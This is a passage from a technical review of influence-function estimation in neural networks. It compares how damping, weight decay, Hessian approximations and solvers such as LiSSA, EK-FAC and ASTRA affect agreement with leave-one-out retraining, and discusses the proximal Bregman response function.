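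Deep networks with a large top eigenvalue could still have bad estimates if their Hessian also changes rapidly, because rapid change loosens the error bound of Lyu and colleagues. Basu and colleagues suggest that curvature may be an upper bound on the approximation error, but they do not derive such a bound.

In their replication, Epifano and colleagues write that the top eigenvalue rose significantly with width and depth, but a figure caption in the same paper reports no difference. They reject the explanation anyway, because the correlation did not fall as their networks grew.

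Basu and colleagues also supported their explanation with an experiment in which they raised the weight decay factor from 0.03 to 0.075. The Spearman correlation improved from 0.47 to 0.72, and the curvature fell substantially. But weight decay also adds the same constant to every eigenvalue of the Hessian. Raising it to 0.075 makes the curvature 2.5 times larger in any direction where the data contribute none. The bound of Lyu and colleagues has the cube of the smallest curvature in its denominator, so the bound would become about 16 times smaller if nothing else changed. The improvement therefore fits an explanation based on small eigenvalues at least as well.

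### A theory of the weight-decay result

Zhang and Zhang (2021), in *Rethinking Influence Functions of Neural Networks in the Over-parameterized Regime*, explain the effect of regularisation for very wide two-layer networks. Such a network behaves almost like a linear model, so they can directly calculate the effect of removing an example. They use squared error and a penalty that keeps the parameters near their starting values.

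The true effect of removing a training example z depends mainly on how wrong the network is about z when trained without it, but the influence formula uses the error on z after training with it. If regularisation is weak, a wide network fits z almost perfectly, so its error and gradient on z are close to zero. The formula then predicts that removing z will change almost nothing, even if a network trained without z would get it badly wrong.

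Let ρ be the strength of the penalty and k the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix, which measures how similar the training examples are from the network's point of view. Zhang and Zhang prove that, apart from a correction that is usually small, the formula's relative error is at least

k / (k + ρ)

If ρ is nine times k, the error is at least 10%. If they are equal, it is at least 50%, and as ρ approaches zero, the formula misses nearly the whole effect. In experiments on two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10, the measured error followed this lower bound well for values of ρ from 1/16 to 16.

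When an example supplies most of the curvature in some direction, removing it leaves a much flatter loss, but the formula still uses the old curvature. This failure has little to do with errors in inverting the Hessian. Zhang and Zhang also derive an upper bound from the largest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix, but they note that it is generally meaningless. That eigenvalue grows with the number of examples, so the bound allows an error of nearly 100%.

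Their results also suggest that width alone does not make the effect of removing a training example unpredictable. They calculated leave-one-out effects from the linear-like model, without using the inverse-Hessian formula, and compared them with actual retraining. On MNIST, the Pearson correlation rose from 0.977 at a width of 10,000 units to 0.996 at 80,000. These were two-layer networks in which only the first layer was trained, so the result may not hold for deeper ones.

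### MNIST and CIFAR-10

Basu and colleagues returned to Koh and Liang's network, again with a tenth of the MNIST training set and the same numbers of training and retraining steps. With a weight decay factor of 0.001, the estimates for the 100 most influential training images agreed well with retraining for many of the test images. Without weight decay, the estimates were poor for every test image. The correlation between the estimates and the retraining results began to fall once the factor exceeded 0.01.

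The result depended heavily on the choice of test image. With weight decay, and using only the most influential training images, the Spearman correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92. When Basu, Pope and Feizi pooled eight test images with high, medium and low losses, the correlation was 0.78.

The correlation also depended on the training images, and was much lower for 100 images around the 30th percentile of influence than for the top 100. Basu and colleagues conclude that only the estimates for the most influential images are precise. But the correlation would fall even if every estimate were equally precise, because the images in the lower group differ less in influence.

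Suppose the estimates are perfect and retraining adds random noise with standard deviation σ. If the true effects have standard deviation s, the expected correlation is about

s / √(s² + σ²)

This is 0.95 when s is three times σ and 0.29 when s is 0.3 times σ. A low correlation may therefore come from the retraining rather than the formula.

For larger networks, they used the full MNIST dataset and CIFAR-10. For each network, they took the 40 most influential training images and retrained the network without each one in turn, for 6% of the original number of steps. The table gives the Spearman correlations for the test image with the highest loss. The networks are listed roughly from shallow to deep, and the weight decay factor is 0.001 wherever it is used.

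| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, none | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | 0.87 | 0.35 | not tested | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

When the networks are trained with weight decay, the correlations fall as the networks get deeper on both datasets. This is the study's main evidence about depth in realistic networks. The networks also differ in width, number of parameters and type of connection, so depth may not be the cause of the fall.

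The last column does not fit the pattern. Without weight decay on CIFAR-10, LeNet, the shallowest network, has the lowest correlation, while VGG13, VGG14 and ResNet-18 all do well. Their correlations are even higher without weight decay than with it, as are their Pearson correlations. This complicates the advice to use weight decay, which Basu and colleagues limit to certain architectures and datasets. They suggest that different architectures may need different amounts.

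Each correlation is based on only 40 images, so some of these differences may be due to chance. If the images are treated as a random sample, the 95% intervals for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 are about 0.13 to 0.65 with weight decay and 0.48 to 0.82 without it. The differences for the two VGG networks are even smaller. Sampling error of this size can't explain LeNet's drop from 0.69 with weight decay to 0.09 without it. The table therefore gives stronger evidence that weight decay can help than that it can hurt.

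The choice of test image also affected these results. With weight decay on CIFAR-10, moving from the highest-loss image to one with a median loss left VGG13's correlation at 0.63 but lowered ResNet-50's from 0.36 to 0.09. The result also depends on the type of correlation. LeNet's Pearson correlation on MNIST was 0.83, while its Spearman correlation was 0.51. A few images with large effects can produce a high Pearson correlation even when the others are ranked poorly.

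Basu and colleagues say the precise reasons for the differences between architectures are hard to establish. They suspect the shape of the loss, their fourth proposed cause, but did not test it separately.

### CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

The estimates were worse on harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, Basu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with weight decay from several initialisations. The correlations were poor for test images with both high and median losses. In a test that pooled several images, the Pearson correlation was 0.15 and the Spearman correlation was 0.11.

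They then trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs, and picked two test images at random: a kit fox, with a loss of 2.634, and a gila monster (a lizard), with a loss of 0.081. For each test image, they retrained the model 50 times, each time leaving out one of the 50 most influential training images. Each retraining was a warm start that ran for two epochs, or passes through the data, about 5% of the original training. The Pearson and Spearman correlations were below 0.15 for both test images.

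A control run showed that the network was still unsettled. When they trained it for two more epochs on all the data, one test loss fell by 0.679 and the other rose by 0.066. The fall must have been for the kit fox, since the gila monster's loss was too small to drop that far, so the gila monster's loss rose, nearly doubling. Overall accuracy rose by only 0.034 percentage points.

Changes this large can easily hide the effect of removing one photograph in 1.2 million, but they lower the correlation only if they differ between retraining runs. If every run had lowered the kit fox's loss by exactly 0.679, the ranking of the 50 removals would have stayed the same. Basu and colleagues did observe high variability in the retrained losses, and they conjecture that incomplete convergence is partly responsible. The average gradient had a norm of 20.18 in their network and 15.89 in a standard pre-trained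 ResNet-50, so incomplete convergence is not peculiar to their network.

The ImageNet result therefore does not show how accurate the formula is at that scale. Even perfect estimates could have scored below 0.15 if the retraining was noisy enough. Basu and colleagues raise this doubt themselves and suggest removing groups of images to get a more reliable comparison.

The lists of influential images could still look convincing. For the kit fox, they included a red wolf, a dingo and a basenji, but also an iguana and an African elephant. Visual similarity is therefore a poor way to check whether an estimate predicts the effect of removing an image.

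### Repeating the training run

K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, asked whether two training runs on the same data give the same influence scores. They trained small convolutional networks with weight decay to distinguish either two MNIST digits, using 1,000 training images, or two handwritten letters from CoMNIST, a similar dataset. The two runs in each comparison differed only in the initialisation, the order of the data or the batch size. For each of 200 test images, they correlated the two runs' scores over all the training images, then averaged the 200 correlations.

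The table shows the average Spearman correlations on MNIST. The last column is for a simpler score, the product of the training and test gradients without the inverse Hessian.

| What changed between runs | Leave-one-out retraining | Influence function | Gradient product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initialisation | 0.037 | 0.014 | 0.664 |
| Data order | 0.046 | 0.066 | 0.774 |
| Batch size | 0.116 | 0.010 | 0.704 |

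Influence function scores from one run barely predicted the ranking in another. Agreement was somewhat better among the most influential images: across initialisations, the top tenths of the two rankings shared about 26% of their images, compared with 10% expected by chance.

The gradient product is much more repeatable, so the inverse Hessian seems to add a lot of variation. K and Søgaard computed the inverse exactly, so a poor approximation is not the reason, and they found that small changes in damping altered the scores considerably. But leave-one-out retraining is about as unrepeatable, even though it doesn't use a Hessian. K and Søgaard conclude that leave-one-out retraining cannot serve as a gold standard for deep networks.

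Repeatable scores can still be inaccurate. In another test, K and Søgaard added mislabelled images with a small visual trigger to the training data, then checked whether each method picked them out for test images with the same trigger. The gradient product did so on MNIST but not on the letters.

Averaging over 20 models helped little. On MNIST, it raised the agreement between two sets of leave-one-out scores from 0.050 to 0.130, while the agreement for influence functions stayed near zero. The tasks were easy, with accuracies of 95% to 100%, so most removals probably had tiny effects that noise could hide.

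These results seem to conflict with Basu and colleagues' finding that their correlations varied little across initialisations of two small MNIST networks, but the two groups measured different things. A network's influence estimates can agree with the effects of retraining that network, even if the rankings of training examples by both measures are different in a second network. Basu and colleagues also used the test image with the highest loss and the 40 most influential training images, where the effects are largest.

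Later work attributes more of the error to retraining. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) cites Mlodozeniec and colleagues for the finding that random initialisation and training account for a large part of the leave-one-out error. Sindlinger and colleagues write that researchers increasingly question leave-one-out retraining as a target, even when they can compute it exactly.

### One step size per dataset

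Dividing each "ground truth" value in the 2020 study by −1/n gives a finite difference with step h = −1/n. The division does not affect how well the estimates match, because n is the same for every example in a dataset. The study therefore compares a derivative at zero with the average slope over that step.

Removing a single training example corresponds to a step of one over the size of the training set, which is about 1/150 for Iris, 1/60,000 for MNIST and 1/1,200,000 for ImageNet. The network and the task also differ between these datasets, so the study cannot isolate the effect of step size.

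A mismatch between the derivative and the quotient at one step size can come from a bend in the response function, a jump to another minimum or noise in retraining. In the earlier example with curvature 0.01, the derivative was −100 but the quotient at ε = 0.001 was −68. A straight response would also give −68 if retraining had put the parameter 0.032 too high. A second run at ε = 0.0001 could distinguish these two cases. If the response bends, the quotient moves to −99, close to the derivative. If the response is straight and the error is again 0.032, the quotient becomes +220.

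## How the inverse Hessian is approximated, and what damping changes

An influence estimate can be wrong because the derivative poorly predicts the effect of retraining, or because the computed value differs from the derivative. Fisher, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical and Computational Guarantees for Influence Diagnostics*, call the second kind of error computational error and bound it for convex models such as logistic regression.

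With p parameters, the Hessian H has p² entries, or about 650 trillion for a ResNet-50 with 25.5 million parameters, and inverting it takes about p³ operations. Practical methods therefore use Hessian-vector products Hv and never store H itself. Automatic differentiation software can compute Hv for any vector v in about the time it takes to compute a few gradients.

The vector we want is u = H⁻¹q, where q is the gradient of the test loss. If H is positive definite, this u is the unique minimum of

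Q(u) = ½ uᵀHu − qᵀu

because the gradient of Q is Hu − q, which is zero exactly when Hu = q. Iterative solvers search for this minimum while the network's own parameters stay fixed.

### Conjugate gradient

Conjugate gradient is a classical method for such problems. Its inputs are q and a procedure for computing Hv. It starts with u = 0 and sets both the residual r and the search direction d to q. Each step then does the following:

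1. Compute α = rᵀr / dᵀHd.
2. Replace u by u + αd.
3. Compute the new residual r′ = r − αHd.
4. Replace d by r′ + (r′ᵀr′ / rᵀr) d, and r by r′.

The first two lines move u to the lowest point of Q along d. The last line computes a new direction in which further movement does not undo earlier progress. In exact arithmetic, the method needs at most as many steps as H has distinct eigenvalues, so it needs at most two steps if the only curvatures are 1 and 0.001.

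The denominator dᵀHd is positive for every nonzero d only if H is positive definite. If the curvatures are 1 and −1 and q = (1, 1), the denominator is 1 − 1 = 0 and the method fails at the first step, even though the solution H⁻¹q = (1, −1) exists. If the denominator is negative, the calculation continues but moves u to a maximum of Q along d instead of a minimum.

Every step also requires multiplying a vector by the Hessian of the whole training set. Using a mini-batch, a small random sample of the data, would take much less computation, but Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) note in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* that conjugate gradient works poorly with the noise this adds.

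### LiSSA

Koh and Liang used LiSSA, the "Linear time Stochastic Second-Order Algorithm", which works with mini-batches. It rests on the series 1/a = 1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + …, which also holds for matrices if all the eigenvalues of I − A lie between −1 and 1. Adding up the terms one at a time, with a learning rate η to scale the Hessian, gives the recursion

u ← u − η(H̃u − q)

where H̃ is the Hessian on a fresh mini-batch. This is stochastic gradient descent on Q.

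Without mini-batch noise, each step multiplies the error in a direction of curvature σ by 1 − ησ. The error shrinks only if ησ is between 0 and 2, so the largest curvature limits η, and the smallest determines how long the method takes. For example, with curvatures of 1 and 0.001, q = (1, 1), η = 1 and a starting point of u = 0, the first component is correct after one step. The second should be 1,000, but it is 632 after 1,000 steps and 993 after 5,000.

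If the curvature σ is −0.005 and the learning rate η is 1, each step multiplies the error by 1 − ησ = 1.005, so the error grows. After 1,000 steps the method gives about +29,000, when the correct component is −200. No positive learning rate fixes this, because 1 − ησ is above 1 whenever σ is negative.

Mini-batches can make LiSSA diverge even when the average curvature is positive in every direction. Suppose 1% of the training examples have a curvature of 100 in some direction and the others have none, so that the average is 1. With η = 0.5, using the whole dataset halves the error in that direction at every step. Using one random example per step leaves the error unchanged in 99% of steps and multiplies it by −49 in the rest, so the average squared error grows about 25-fold per step.

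Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions*, proved a convergence condition that accounts for this noise. Under an assumption that rules out such extreme examples, the batch size should be at least about twice the ratio of the sum of all the curvatures to the largest one. They estimated these quantities for several networks and recommended 150 steps with batches of 100 images for a ResNet-18, and 2,000 steps with batches of 200 tokens for Mistral, a language model with 7 billion parameters. More steps do not remove the remaining sampling error, which depends on the learning rate and the batch size.

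These step counts assume damping of λ = 5, which Klochkov and Liu chose for demonstration. Their formula for the number of steps is 2/(λη), so with λ = 0.01 Mistral would need about a million steps.

### What damping does to each direction

Damping replaces H⁻¹ with (H + λI)⁻¹, so the amplification in a direction of curvature σ becomes 1/(σ + λ) instead of 1/σ.

| Curvature | No damping | λ = 0.001 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 |
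|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 91 | 50 | 9.1 |
| 0.001 | 1000 | 500 | 91 | 9.9 |
| 0 | none | 1000 | 100 | 10 |
| −0.005 | −200 | −250 | 200 | 10.5 |

For positive curvatures, damping mostly affects the flat directions. With λ = 0.01, the amplification falls from 1000 to about 91 at curvature 0.001, but by only about 1% at curvature 1.

A negative curvature is more dangerous because a little damping makes the amplification larger. For a curvature of −0.005, the amplification grows without limit as λ approaches 0.005, and is −10,000 at λ = 0.0049 and +10,000 at λ = 0.0051. To avoid this, λ must be well above the size of the most negative eigenvalue. Schioppa and colleagues found an eigenvalue of about −5 in a ResNet, which would require a λ well above 5. All curvatures much smaller than 5 would then get nearly the same amplification.

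When λ is much larger than every curvature, (H + λI)⁻¹ is close to I/λ. The estimate then ranks training examples by the dot product of their gradients with the test gradient, a simpler score that K and Søgaard found more repeatable. The simplest of the three Hessian approximations used by Sindlinger and colleagues is a version of this score, the cosine between the two gradients.

Stopping a solver early has an effect similar to damping. Wang and colleagues show that J steps of the LiSSA recursion at learning rate η act roughly like extra damping of 1/(ηJ). In the example above, 100 steps with η = 1 and λ = 0 give 95 in the flat direction, close to the 91 that λ = 0.01 gives.

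### How damping changes the question

Suppose we add a penalty on the distance from the trained parameters to the reweighted objective:

J(θ) + ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θ(0)‖²

At ε = 0 the penalty and its gradient are both zero at θ(0), so the trained model is still a stationary point. The Hessian there is H + λI. Repeating the original derivation gives

dθ/dε = −(H + λI)⁻¹ g

The damped formula is the exact derivative for a different problem, in which the retrained model is also kept near the original one. Weight decay, by contrast, is part of training, so retraining without an example includes it too.

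Damping introduces error if the goal is to estimate the original derivative. In the earlier example of a flat direction with curvature 0.001, setting λ = 0.01 reduces the predicted effect of removing one of 1,000 examples from the correct value of 1 to 0.091.

However, the damped answer may be closer to what training does. In the earlier example of unfinished training, after 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, the response in this flat direction was about 95 instead of 1,000. Under Wang and colleagues' rule, that run corresponds to damping of 1/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.01, which gives a response of 91. In their experiments, they set λ from the learning rate and length of training in much the same way. The values ranged from 0.0009 for a regression network trained for 20 epochs to 0.10 for an image classifier trained for three.

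Damping can also compensate for nonlinearity in the response function. For the loss μθ²/2 + θ⁴/4, the exact response to a weight change ε satisfies θ(μ + θ²) = −ε, which is the damped formula with λ = θ². With μ = 0.01, the correct λ is about 0.0046 for ε = 0.001 and 0.04 for ε = 0.01. No single λ works for both, and choosing the right one requires already knowing θ. Damping can therefore improve the prediction of retraining while making the solution of Hu = q less accurate, so agreement with retraining does not by itself show that the solver is accurate.

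### The Gauss–Newton matrix

The Gauss–Newton matrix avoids negative curvature without a large λ. The loss depends on the parameters through the network's outputs, so differentiating it twice splits the Hessian into two parts:

H = G + R

For a single training example, let J be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters, and let B be the Hessian of the loss with respect to the outputs. The Gauss–Newton matrix G is the average of JᵀBJ over the training set. The remainder R contains the second derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters, each multiplied by the derivative of the loss with respect to that output.

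For any direction v, vᵀGv is the average of (Jv)ᵀB(Jv), which cannot be negative if the loss is convex in the outputs, as squared error and cross-entropy are. Dropping R therefore removes all negative eigenvalues. It is equivalent to treating the network as linear in its parameters near θ(0) while keeping the curvature of the loss.

For instance, suppose a model outputs ab, with a = b = 1 and a target of 0.5, so the loss is (ab − 0.5)²/2. The Hessian H has eigenvalues 2.5 and −0.5, and G has eigenvalues 2 and 0. G can't be inverted because it has a zero eigenvalue, so researchers use G + λI, which is positive definite for any positive λ. If the target were 1, the model would fit it exactly, so R would be zero and H would equal G.

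*Better Hessians Matter* cautions that R can contain useful information, and that the practice of discarding it comes from optimisation, where numerical stability matters more. Bae and colleagues, who proposed using G for influence functions, showed that this also changes the retraining problem whose derivative the formula gives.

### Kronecker-factored approximations

The Gauss–Newton matrix is as large as the Hessian. K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) makes it small enough to invert directly, in two steps.

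K-FAC first ignores interactions between layers, which leaves one block of G per layer. The gradient for a layer's weights combines the layer's inputs a with the gradients s at its outputs, so the block is the average of aaᵀ ⊗ ssᵀ, where ⊗ multiplies each entry of the first matrix by the whole second matrix. K-FAC approximates this block by averaging aaᵀ and ssᵀ separately, then combining the two averages with ⊗. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full block has a trillion entries, while the two averages have a million each.

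The replacement is exact if a and s are independent, but it can be wrong if they aren't. With a single weight, suppose half the examples have a² = 2 and s² = 0, and the other half have a² = 0 and s² = 2. The true curvature, the average of a²s², is 0, but K-FAC multiplies the average of a² by the average of s² and gets 1 × 1 = 1.

EK-FAC corrects K-FAC's eigenvalues. It keeps the directions K-FAC finds but re-estimates the curvature along each one as the average squared gradient in that direction. This fixes the one-weight example. In larger layers the directions can also be wrong, and EK-FAC doesn't correct them. Convolutional layers require further assumptions about how gradients vary across the image.

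Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC for their large language models. Its main weakness compared with LiSSA is that there is no simple way to make it more accurate by using more computing time.

### Solving without damping

Lyu and colleagues propose p-LiSSA, which handles negative eigenvalues without damping or the Gauss–Newton matrix. It multiplies both sides of Hu = g by Hᵀ and applies the LiSSA recursion to the result:

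u ← u − μ(HᵀHu − Hᵀg)

The eigenvalues of HᵀH are the squared curvatures, so none is negative. The recursion converges to H⁻¹g if H is invertible and μ is below 2 divided by the largest squared curvature. Each step requires two Hessian-vector products, computed on independent mini-batches to avoid bias.

Squaring the curvature makes convergence much slower in flat directions. A curvature of 0.001 becomes 0.000001, so with μ = 1 and a gradient component of 1, the method reaches only about 1 of the required 1,000 after 1,000 steps, compared with 632 for LiSSA. The converged result has no damping, but stopping early can suppress flat directions more strongly than ordinary LiSSA does. Lyu and colleagues cite this slow convergence as another reason to restrict the update to parameters with enough curvature.

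On models with 5,000 to 20 million parameters, p-LiSSA had a lower average relative residual, ‖Hu − g‖/‖g‖, than six other solvers. The residual is zero for an exact solution. It averaged 0.039 for p-LiSSA and 0.379 for conjugate gradient, the best of the other six, a reported 9.6-fold reduction.

The comparison is not like for like, because they describe the gain as one in restricted estimation. For the version restricted to 10% of the parameters, they also measured the residual after multiplying by Hᵀ, which shrinks errors in flat directions. For example, an estimate of zero has an ordinary residual of 1, but its residual after the multiplication can be far smaller.

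Even an ordinary residual is a poor measure of error in flat directions. If the curvatures are 1 and 0.001 and g = (1, 0.01), the solution is (1, 10). The estimate (1, 0) leaves out the second component, which makes up nearly all of the solution, but its residual is only about 1% of the size of g.

Lyu and colleagues also did not test attribution. In their class-removal tests, they chose the length of each update by experiment, so the results depend on the update's direction and not on the predicted size of the change.

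### Do better solvers give better attribution?

Wang and colleagues tested this with a solver called ASTRA, which runs the LiSSA recursion on G + λI but uses EK-FAC to rescale each step:

u ← u − α(P + λI)⁻¹[(G̃ + λI)u − q]

Here P is the EK-FAC matrix and G̃ is the Gauss–Newton matrix on a mini-batch. If the iteration starts from zero with α = 1, its first step gives the EK-FAC answer and later steps correct it. If P were exact, no correction would be needed. ASTRA usually converged in under 200 steps, and a learning rate of 0.01 worked in all four settings used to compare it with plain LiSSA. The best rate for LiSSA varied from 0.01 to 1, and its results were very sensitive to the choice.

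They measured attribution with the linear datamodelling score (LDS). For each of 100 random halves of the training set, they trained models with several seeds and averaged the results on a test example. They then added up the influence scores of the examples in each half. The LDS is the Spearman correlation between these sums and the averaged results. For a ResNet-9 on 3,072 photographs from CIFAR-10, this took 5,000 training runs.

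EK-FAC and ASTRA used the same damping, so the comparison isolates the solver. ASTRA had a higher LDS in almost all the settings, which included small image classifiers, two regression tasks and the language model GPT-2. It typically scored around 0.5. The largest gain was on the ResNet-9, where Wang and colleagues report 0.25 for EK-FAC and 0.6 for ASTRA. The 0.6 comes from averaging ASTRA's scores over models trained with different seeds, so the solver may not account for the whole gain. On FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, ASTRA's advantage became much more pronounced after such averaging, which suggests that randomness in training had been hiding it.

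They also tested whether low-curvature directions matter to the estimate. On MNIST and FashionMNIST, with λ lowered to 0.0001, they discarded the part of the solution in directions below a chosen curvature. The LDS fell as they discarded more of these directions. As the solver ran longer, the LDS kept rising even after the high-curvature directions had converged. Low-curvature directions amplify errors, but in these networks they also contained information that the estimate needed.

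*Better Hessians Matter* compares the approximations with the exact Hessian. It uses small fully connected networks trained on 1,617 8-by-8-pixel images of digits, so that the exact Hessian can be computed. Each setting involves about 5,000 retrainings. The paper uses no damping and instead ignores eigenvalues smaller than 0.0001 in absolute value. The exact Hessian did about as well as the Gauss–Newton matrix or better. Next came Gauss–Newton with separate layers, then EK-FAC, then K-FAC.

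The next table shows how much each approximation contributes to the total change from the exact Hessian to K-FAC, for a network with eight layers of 16 units. "Error" is each approximation's share of the added solver error, and "LDS" is its share of the lost attribution score.

| Approximation added | Error, 10 epochs | LDS, 10 epochs | Error, 1,000 epochs | LDS, 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
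| Gauss–Newton | 3.5% | 71.6% | 0.04% | 5.2% |
| Separate layers | 6.7% | 13.1% | 8.3% | 47.0% |
| Kronecker factors (EK-FAC) | 29.6% | −2.3% | 50.7% | 8.7% |
| No eigenvalue correction (K-FAC) | 60.2% | 17.6% | 41.0% | 39.2% |

The size of a solver's error is a poor guide to how much it lowers LDS. After 10 epochs, the Gauss–Newton step added little error but caused most of the loss in LDS, probably because the network still fitted many images badly and R was large. After 1,000 epochs, the step hardly affected LDS, and the gap between the methods had narrowed. Deeper networks had lower scores with every method, including the exact Hessian, so a poor solver cannot be the only reason estimates get worse with depth. However, the networks were tiny, and the experiments kept the eigenvalue cut-off fixed.

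Basu and colleagues found that stochastic estimation reduced accuracy only slightly on Iris, which is compatible with these later results. Their simplest network had only about 40 parameters, making it far easier for an iterative solver than a ResNet-9. They also compared the estimates with the effects of removing single training examples, which are small and harder to measure than the effects of removing half the data. Even so, they describe the approximations in their introduction as "erroneous, especially when the network is deep".

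The same comparison was not possible on ImageNet, because the exact inverse Hessian for a ResNet-50 was infeasible to compute. An inaccurate solver may therefore have contributed to the low correlations there. Running the solver for longer, with the same damping and retrained models, would show how much of the mismatch comes from solver error.

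## What retraining measures, and why it disagrees with the derivative

Bae and colleagues, writing partly in reply to Basu and colleagues, argue that most of the disagreement between influence estimates and retraining would remain even with a perfect solver. They hold that influence estimates for neural networks are fairly accurate, but that they estimate something other than the effect of leave-one-out retraining.

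The main evidence comes from three comparisons. In a logistic regression, the Pearson correlation between the estimated changes in test loss and those from leave-one-out retraining was 0.999. In a multilayer perceptron, a plain fully connected network, it was 0.032. The perceptron's estimates had a correlation of 0.974 with a new target, called the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF).

### Five steps from retraining to the formula

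Bae and colleagues locate the disagreement by starting with retraining from scratch and changing one thing at a time until they reach the influence estimate. Let θₛ be the parameters at the end of training, which need not be a minimum.

| Component | Change to the previous step |
|---|---|
| Warm start | Retraining starts from θₛ, not from the original initialisation |
| Proximity | The objective gains a penalty on the distance from θₛ |
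| Non-convergence | The training loss gives way to a loss that θₛ already minimises |
| Linearisation | A straight-line approximation replaces the network, and a quadratic replaces the loss |
| Solver error | An iterative solver, LiSSA, replaces the exact solution |

The warm-start gap exists because a network can have many minima. Suppose there are two training examples, with losses (θ₁ − 1)²/2 and (θ₂ − 1)²/2, and training goes from (0, 0) to (1, 1). If we remove the second example and retrain from (0, 0), a cold start, training ends at (1, 0) because the remaining loss doesn't depend on θ₂. If we retrain from (1, 1), a warm start, the parameters stay there. The loss on the removed example is 0.5 after the cold start and 0 after the warm start. The influence formula also predicts no change, because the removed example's gradient is zero at (1, 1).

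The proximity gap comes from damping. Bae and colleagues found that more damping widens it but reduces the linearisation and solver errors. Koh and Liang reported that LiSSA was more accurate than conjugate gradient, and Bae and colleagues traced the difference to software that used different damping for the two solvers.

The non-convergence gap is the effect of the training a network still had left when it was stopped early. In an example from Bae and colleagues, retraining a partly trained classifier without one point shifted the decision boundary everywhere, mostly to fit the other points better, while the influence estimate changed it only near the removed point. They regard the effect of the extra training as a nuisance, and consider the influence estimate more useful than retraining for this part of the disagreement.

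Removing larger shares of the training set sharply increased the linearisation error, which arises because the model's response to removal is nonlinear. It also widened the warm-start gap.

### The proximal Bregman objective

The PBRF is the target after the first three changes. With this report's sign convention, it maps a weight change ε to the parameters θ that minimise

(1/n) Σᵢ Dᵢ(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θₛ, xᵢ)) + ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θₛ‖²

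where f(θ, xᵢ) is the network's output for training input xᵢ.

The first term penalises changes in the network's predictions on the training set. Dᵢ is a Bregman divergence, the gap between a convex function and its tangent. If Lᵢ(y) is the loss on example i when the network outputs y, and yₛ is the output of the trained network, then

Dᵢ(y, yₛ) = Lᵢ(y) − Lᵢ(yₛ) − ∇Lᵢ(yₛ)ᵀ(y − yₛ)

This is never negative if the loss is convex in the outputs, and it is zero when the output has not changed. For squared error, ½(y − t)², it reduces to ½(y − yₛ)², with the network's old prediction yₛ in place of the correct answer t.

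The second term changes the weight on z's loss. For removal the change is negative, so a higher loss on z lowers the objective. The third term is the damping penalty.

At ε = 0 the trained parameters minimise this objective even if training stopped early. In the earlier example, the training loss is θ²/2, training stopped at θ = 0.1 and z has the loss θ. The first term is now (θ − 0.1)²/2. Without damping, removing z from the 1,000 examples moves the minimum to 0.101, exactly the +0.001 shift that the influence formula predicts. Ordinary retraining ended at 0.001 instead.

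However, the PBRF does not describe a model that never saw z. When ε = −1/n, z appears twice in the objective, and its two terms add up to

−(1/n) [L_z(yₛ) + ∇L_z(yₛ)ᵀ(y − yₛ)]

This expression is linear in the output y, so it pushes y away from the correct answer at a constant strength. That push is only as strong as the gradient that remains after training. For examples that a network already fits, the PBRF therefore has the same weakness that Zhang and Zhang found in the influence formula.

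### How large the five components are

Bae and colleagues measured each component as the average distance, over the training set, between the outputs of the network before the change and the network after it. They repeated this for 20 randomly chosen removals per network. The table shows some of their results.

| Model and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
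|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, medical data | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Perceptron, energy data | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.016 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Perceptron, FashionMNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
| AlexNet, MNIST | 13.403 | 0.001 | 0.118 | 0.000 | 0.013 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 5.827 | 4.435 | 3.280 | 0.000 | 0.003 |
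| Small transformer, news text | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

The rows have different scales, so values can only be compared within a row. The warm-start gap is the largest or close to it in every network. Non-convergence matters most for the transformer, which trained for only ten epochs. The proximity gap is also usually large, but for AlexNet it is smaller than the solver error.

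The small errors in the last two columns are weaker evidence of accuracy than they seem. Removing one example from thousands hardly changes the outputs under the proximal objective, so the target and the estimate both stay close to the original network, and therefore to each other. Estimating no change would also give a small error.

The correlations are a better test because they are high only when the estimates distinguish between examples. For five networks trained on a tenth of MNIST, the Pearson correlation between influence estimates and the PBRF ranged from 0.81 to 0.99. With warm-start retraining it ranged from −0.28 to 0.51, and with cold-start retraining from −0.55 to 0.45. If each correlation is based on 20 removals, chance would produce values between about −0.44 and 0.44, so most of the retraining results are indistinguishable from zero.

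Bae and colleagues also removed random examples, while Basu and colleagues picked the most influential ones, whose effects stand out more from the noise. This may partly explain why the correlation of 0.032 is so much lower than most of those in the 2020 study.

### Does the new target rescue the method?

The PBRF uses the same trained parameters and damping as the influence estimate, and Bae and colleagues designed it so that the two differ only through linearisation and solver error. High agreement between them is therefore partly due to this design. The agreement does show that the response to removing one example is close to linear under this objective, which could have been false. Developers can also use the PBRF as a target for comparing solvers, but high agreement cannot show that the PBRF is worth estimating.

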